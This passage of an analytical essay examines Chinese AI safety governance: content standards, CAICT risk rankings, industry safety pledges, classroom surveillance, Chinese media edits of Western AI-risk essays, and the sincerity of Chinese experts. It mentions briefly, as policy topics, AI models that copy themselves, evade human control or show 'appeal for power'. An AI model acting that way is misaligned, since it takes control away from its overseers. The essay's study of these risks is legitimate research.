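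A body involved in drafting the standard helped create a set of sample questions that apply these categories broadly. In the samples, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and a public artwork can count as terrorism or extremism. The samples are a commercial supplement and not part of the standard, so they show how some insiders interpret the rules rather than what every company must do.

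Much of the rest would be familiar abroad. In introducing its translation of the 2024 forerunner, CSET noted that the document listed algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement alongside questions about China's political system and history. An updated version in 2024 also mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the drafters later removed this. In its introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the final standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

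Even so, companies have more definite obligations about content than about losing control of AI. They must file a model with the regulator before releasing it to the public. The law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview that regulation of the most advanced systems does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". In issue #351, Ding recommended the interview.

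CAICT's own priorities are similar. In its November 2025 report, it ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates loss of control over human-level AI as "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots, because it considers loss of control extremely severe but unlikely soon. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. It also acknowledges that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent.

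The ranking is easier to defend as a guide to this year's inspections than as a guide to research. A small chance of an extremely severe outcome can matter more than a likely but modest one. The ranking also counts immature technology against a risk twice, since that immaturity is a large part of why the risk is unlikely for now. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop, starting work on it only when the technology matures would be too late.

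### Comparing Chinese and American documents

Siddiqui and colleagues offer a more systematic comparison than a weekly newsletter can. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese, and sorted them by the risk and governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers independently judged how much China and the United States agreed on each topic, and the team settled differences between their judgments by discussion.

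| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots |

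China and the United States agreed most about ordinary product quality. The researchers found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of these dangers in the United States. Both countries wanted evaluations, but Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities that matter to national security.

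The researchers were looking for topics the two governments could discuss, so they examined strong and moderate overlaps in detail and spent little time on weak ones. The American company documents they compared were technical descriptions of particular models, while the Chinese ones included general white papers, which give companies more room to discuss risk. Much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded.

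The paper is also only partly independent of ChinAI. Ding is one of its eight authors, and it cites issue #261 and his translation of the first results for CAICT's benchmark, so a mistake in that translation could appear in both the newsletter and the paper. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from official databases and company publications, so the wider comparison doesn't depend on what Ding chose to cover in ChinAI.

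### Seventeen companies make promises

The paper's documents predate the best-known Chinese company pledge. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They made six promises:

- to set up safety teams and manage risk throughout a model's development and use;
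- to test models, including by red-teaming, before releasing or updating them;
- to protect training data and users' data;
- to secure the hardware and software that models run on;
- to disclose models' abilities, limits and risks;
- to research the safety of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the promises are substantive. He first cites their similarity to the Seoul Commitments, which Western companies and Zhipu made at an international summit in May 2024. Some of the wording is identical. He also points out that the industry ministry guides the AIIA, and that an earlier AIIA pledge, from 2019 and 2020, was the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

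The history is the more persuasive part of this argument because it shows how a voluntary text can become law. But it is one precedent, and the state already wanted to control what the public sees, which recommendation algorithms and deepfakes directly affect. Rules on dangerous capabilities would do less to help it control that, and might slow down companies that the government wants to succeed.

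Singer acknowledges that the Chinese signatories promised only "realistic safety risk baselines", an important difference from Seoul, where companies promised to define red lines (levels of risk they would not accept) and to plan what to do if a model reached them. He suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid the appearance of another crackdown on technology companies.

China Media Project supports its doubts about the pledge by noting that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard, which emphasises socialist values. It also asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models contained praise for government policy but no programmes, while the response from Alibaba's model included some recommendations.

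This shows that the companies censor their models. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, which mentions data poisoning, bias and uncontrollable agents but no political subject. A company can filter answers about Uyghurs because the law requires it and still test for cyberattacks because it fears them. The more practical worry is that safety staff who spend their time on political questions have less time for other risks.

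### Shared reputations

Ding returned to the commitments in issue #344, in January 2026, and also linked to a paper on "reputation collectives", groups of companies whose reputations rise and fall together. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds research, he gave the example of airlines, where one crash makes people doubt every airline, so each has an interest in the others' safety. He was exploring whether this helps explain safety gains in civil aviation and nuclear power, where international industry associations carried out much of the safety work. He conceded that self-regulation is sometimes "greenwashing or a public relations exercise".

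One Chinese AI company's failure is most likely to hurt the others in foreign markets, where buyers and governments often judge "Chinese AI" as a group. The pledge's signatories wrote that "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community". A failure is less likely to hurt competitors in China, where users of a chatbot that leaks data can switch to a rival the same day, so the rival may gain.

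CAICT reports its scores anonymously, so the public learns that two of 15 models are high risk but not which two. Some suspicion therefore falls on all three developers, which gives each a reason to want the others to improve. But the safest company gets no credit for its work. Anonymous totals also lack the details that airlines learn from in public investigations, such as which aircraft failed and why.

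### Have the companies kept their word?

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article, is more sceptical than Singer. It reports that DeepSeek was missing from a slightly expanded second round of commitments that summer, and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. A reader objected that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had described in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original promises. If so, DeepSeek's absence means little, although companies' accounts of their own compliance are weak evidence that they complied.

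The wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken the pledge. An outsider can check whether a company has a safety team or publishes a model's limitations, but not whether it met a "realistic" baseline that it never published. The text also sets no deadlines or penalties.

More recent events suggest that Chinese companies are doing more, though not necessarily because they promised to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in its autumn 2026 briefs on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. ByteDance's cloud subsidiary and Zhipu had both signed in 2024, but Moonshot, which makes Kimi, was not among the 17 signatories. Pressure from customers, regulators or the wave of AI-assisted hacking could explain all three steps just as well.

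In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that, in its own tests of advanced models, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to a September brief, the regulator has flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks, so it may now be paying more attention to loss of control.

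## What Chinese media report and what they leave out

In ChinAI issue #357 (4 May 2026), Ding translated a lecturer's complaint about teaching under AI cameras, "Under the Camera's Gaze, I Changed from a University Lecturer into a 'Performer'". Perpetual Light Studio, a Chinese journalism outlet, published the original. According to a newsletter summary of the translation by the human rights group HRF (2026), cameras track students' attention and behaviour, and the systems also examine lecturers' speech and gestures and check whether a lecture triggers "sensitive keywords".

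The lecturer, who uses the pseudonym Xiaoxi, teaches ideological and political education. Xiaoxi had hoped for a brilliant classroom but, under constant surveillance, now aims for "the avoidance of errors and compliance". Xiaoxi is describing self-censorship from experience and, in that passage, blames nobody. HRF does assign blame, writing that classrooms "are being redesigned to serve authoritarian propaganda". English readers have reason to distinguish Xiaoxi's complaint from HRF's accusation, which would be far riskier to publish in China.

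Six months later, a screenshot linked to Nanjing University's new classroom camera system spread online and, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), set off an intense debate. The system could calculate a "head-up rate", the share of students looking up rather than down at their phones. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) ("Controversy over Nanjing University's AI count of classroom head-up rates") reported that several universities already used AI to record such figures. *China Newsweek*, a magazine of the state-run China News Service, found that the winning bid for the Nanjing project was more than 31.5 million yuan and that the specifications required face detection. An economics lecturer at a Henan university told the magazine that their college posts low head-up rates in its group chat, which embarrasses the teachers concerned.

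On 4 November, the university denied that attendance would affect grades and said it no longer counted head-up rates. The next day, a commentator in the *Beijing Youth Daily* argued that smart classrooms must not become surveillance tools, and pointed out that no clear rules cover who may collect data on students' expressions and movements or how long they may keep it. The commentator blamed universities for finding it easier to enforce discipline than to reform teaching, and lecturers for reading out the same old slides.

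The commentator endorsed the national drive for digital education but did not mention that central ministries also encourage monitoring. According to CSET's summary, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* advocates uses of AI that include more effective classroom surveillance of teachers and students.

The National Education Rumour-Refuting Platform, an official site, called worries about privacy reasonable but treated many specific claims as rumours. It complained, for instance, that people mistake options in a tender for functions in use. But if Nanjing University "no longer" counted head-up rates, it had presumably counted them before. The platform also quoted the university as saying that it does not collect facial data "without authorisation". *China Newsweek* and the *Beijing Youth Daily* left out "without authorisation", which made the denial sound firmer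 than it was.

The most political part of the account Ding translated was about software that checks lectures for sensitive words. Neither the newspaper's commentator nor the platform discussed it. They may have been cautious, or the Nanjing system may not have had that function. Still, state-run media were willing to criticise how universities used the cameras.

### Sixty-one reports on four American essays

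AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) comes closer to a sample of Chinese coverage of advanced AI than ChinAI's archive does. Its author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources |
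|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | Keeping the United States ahead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence | over 20 |
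| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic) | The risks of powerful AI and defences against them | over 20 |

In 85 percent of the sources, the writer took no position on the essay. The study's author calls the pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but the figure supports only "serious". An editor who runs a neutral summary thinks it will interest readers, but may not agree with the essay.

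Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Judging by these figures, somewhat more than half of the sources on the other three essays mentioned the competition, though almost always in passing.

Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. It kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another outlet wrote about misuse of AI "for seizing power" in general terms where Amodei had written about the Chinese government.

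Readers of these versions would learn what Amodei thinks AI could do to a society, but not that he regards their government as a leading example of the danger. The popular WeChat account AI Era called him "gentle and elegant", which is unusually warm for a prominent supporter of restrictions on chip exports to China.

Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The author estimates that over a million people read about "AI 2027", and that as many read about Amodei's essay. State-affiliated outlets showed less interest. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered both, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

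### The first reactions to "AI 2027"

An earlier survey examined nine Chinese articles, videos, blog posts and discussions about "AI 2027", mostly from the first few days after its release in April 2025. Five of the nine mentioned the rivalry with the United States, close to the 60 percent in the later study. But reactions were more divided than the later study's figure of 85 percent neutral suggests. Some people took the scenario seriously, while others called it semi-science fiction or suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy. Many users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, objected to the scenario's portrayal of China.

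The frankest writers had smaller audiences. AI Era's article, which also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline that left out every event involving China. A writer on a developers' site presented "AI 2027" as science fiction and retold most of it, including China's theft of an American model and the references to Taiwan. That post had 24 views two weeks later.

Another blogger covered Chinese espionage but thinly disguised China as "East Big" (东大). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that coded speech on Weibo and WeChat makes it harder for governments to train censorship software on foreign posts. Such speech also hinders researchers, who would miss this blogger if they searched only for China's usual name in Chinese.

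Several writers also gave the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages when it has 71, so they had probably copied from one another. If AI Era cuts a passage and ten people base their summaries on its article, a researcher doing the later study will count eleven omissions that come from one decision.

### Who made the cuts?

Individual writers and editors probably made most of the cuts without state instruction, according to the 61-source study. The cuts varied widely, and some sources discussed China directly. If propaganda officials had ordered the cuts, outlets would probably have removed the same passages at about the same time, and uncut versions would have started to disappear. A secret order could still have gone only to the largest outlets. Researchers could look for one among the leaked directives that China Digital Times collects, or save each article on the day it appears and check later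 for changes.

Self-censorship is the explanation that best fits the small, precise edits. Cutting one paragraph from a very long essay saves hardly any space, and changing "CCP" to "large state entities" saves none. Self-censorship also fits the contrast between AI Era, which has millions of followers to lose, and the blogger with 24 views. The earlier survey suggested that writers feared losing their accounts, or worse.

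Audience interest is a better explanation for short summaries. According to Bit Wise (2024) in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, Chinese outlets quickly translate people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so readers clearly want Western views. They may care more about when machines will overtake humans than about deterrence theory, which would help explain why only six sources covered "Superintelligence Strategy". But that essay was also politically sensitive, so self-censorship could explain the limited coverage equally well.

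The Zhihu discussion of "AI 2027" suggests that fear of boring readers wasn't the main reason Chinese media left out China. The thread had over 155,000 views within two weeks, and its users argued at length about chip controls and anti-China bias, so an editor who wanted clicks had good reason to include the US-China rivalry.

To separate self-censorship from audience interest, researchers could count how often Chinese summaries keep passages about China that are hostile to the party, and how often they keep neutral or flattering ones of similar length and importance. If editors cut both kinds about equally, they probably thought readers would find geopolitics dull, but if they cut mainly the hostile ones, self-censorship is the better explanation. Interviews with editors would help less than one might expect, because "our readers weren't interested" is also the safest answer for an editor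 who was afraid.

The state also influences self-censorship. An editor may know what to remove without being told, because officials punished a colleague for something similar years ago.

### Was there a state-led narrative?

The four essays were freely accessible, widely covered and not systematically politicised, so the study's author infers that China had "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI" in May 2026.

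The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the authorities had not imposed a standard way of reporting these essays. A government can have a firm view of advanced AI and still see no need to respond to American forecasts. A state narrative should be sought in leaders' speeches, the *People's Daily* and party journals, but the study sampled coverage of four foreign essays instead.

The earlier survey instead attributed the light censorship to low readership of "AI 2027" and to censors' focus on material that could mobilise crowds. The later estimate of more than a million readers casts doubt on the first reason. The second could still be right, since a forecast about AI research gives people no immediate reason to protest.

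The author's inference also applied only to May. That July, Xi Jinping headlined the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, and the same month he called for action to prevent loss of control. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could escape human constraints. The earlier survey had proposed three signs that Beijing had made the subject a priority: official messaging of this kind, consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, and more uniform discussion at home.

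Xi's call and the *Qiushi* essay do not show that ordinary media now follow a common line. Repeating the 61-source study with Western essays published after July 2026 could test whether they do. The case for a state-led narrative would be stronger if Chinese summaries had begun to quote Xi or to describe loss of control in the same official phrases.

### When to believe an expert

Experts face the same pressures as editors when they speak about their own views. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* nevertheless argues for treating their public statements as partly sincere. Where the leadership has not settled on a policy, Chinese intellectuals have considerable leeway to comment on their own fields, so their statements give some indication of what they think. Many of the warnings were also made in speeches to Chinese audiences, which supports the same conclusion.

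The essay contains two further signs of sincerity. Huang Tiejun forecast human-level AI for around 2045 in both 2015 and 2024, although the technology and the politics around it had changed enormously in between. Zhang Bo has said that people who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". He had little obvious reason to say this unless he believed it, since it is awkward for a government that wants AI to be both powerful and controllable.

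There are also reasons to doubt that public statements about AI risk in China are sincere. Prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction, and they generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines. Others may talk about AI safety to join what the essay calls a "global class of farsighted technical visionaries". According to the essay, this is more likely when a person's engagement is more recent and less substantive. Zhou Bowen is a mixed case by that standard, because he took up the subject publicly only in recent years but runs a laboratory that does a lot of safety research. Even statements to a Chinese audience may be insincere, since the audience may include the officials who decide on a laboratory's funding.

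Conversations with foreigners need a different kind of caution. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warned that the people at each lab were doing their best to make a good impression. The visit also served as publicity within China, where *The Beijing News* then covered it as proof to foreign experts that China could make breakthroughs. The newspaper quoted an anonymous source who considered the visitors less experienced than the Chinese engineers.

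In 2026 a WIRED reporter attended an AI conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's high-tech district, where sessions covered subjects such as recursive self-improvement. The resulting article is titled *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. On its own, alarm expressed to an American magazine is weaker evidence of sincere concern than the speech about crude machines that Zhang gave at a Chinese conference in Wuzhen in 2022. An expert might want American readers to believe that China takes the danger seriously, but that motive explains much less when the same person has given the same warning in China.

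The two audiences are also becoming harder to separate, and anyone who speaks on a US panel about existential risk now has to expect readers in China too. In April 2026 the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined such a panel, hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders. According to AI Frontiers, a prominent Chinese commentary on the event ran on several sites and stressed Sanders's proposal for an international treaty.

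### Warnings before and after Xi's

Huang wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, co-wrote a paper on the risks of human-level AI in 2021 and signed the pause letter in 2023. Zhang's remarks date from 2022. Neither can have been repeating what Xi said in July 2026, which makes it more likely that they reached their views independently of the party.

The fact that some Chinese experts took Xi's position before he did doesn't prove that they influenced him, partly because his call was not the first sign of official interest in the subject. CAICT was already testing models for "appeal for power" in 2024, and someone who chairs a state-backed laboratory, as Huang does, may learn which topics are welcome before the public does. Chinese experts also said so many incompatible things before 2026, from Huang's support for a pause to Tan Tieniu's complaint about public "panic", that some expert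 would have taken Xi's position first, whatever it was.

An idea can also be independent of the party without being original. Zhou introduced his 45-degree line soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph, and he may well have borrowed the idea from METR.

Agreement with Xi is harder to interpret after July 2026, because even people who aren't worried have a reason to sound worried. In an invented group of 100 experts, 30 are sincerely worried and always say so. If 7 of the other 70 give the same warning for prestige, 30 of the 37 warnings are sincere, or 81 percent. If the country's leader then endorses the warning and the 7 grow to 35, only 30 of the 65 warnings are sincere, or 46 percent, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

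Xi's advisers could also have taken the idea of loss of control from people like Huang, which would explain why Huang and Xi now agree. Matt Sheehan's research on Chinese AI regulation describes academics, journalists and company researchers who digest international debates and feed them into policy.

The best guide to whether experts believe what they have said since July is their earlier record. The next best is any departure from the official position, because a scientist who now calls loss of control a distraction, or who wants China to stop training larger models, takes a risk that someone repeating Xi's warning does not.
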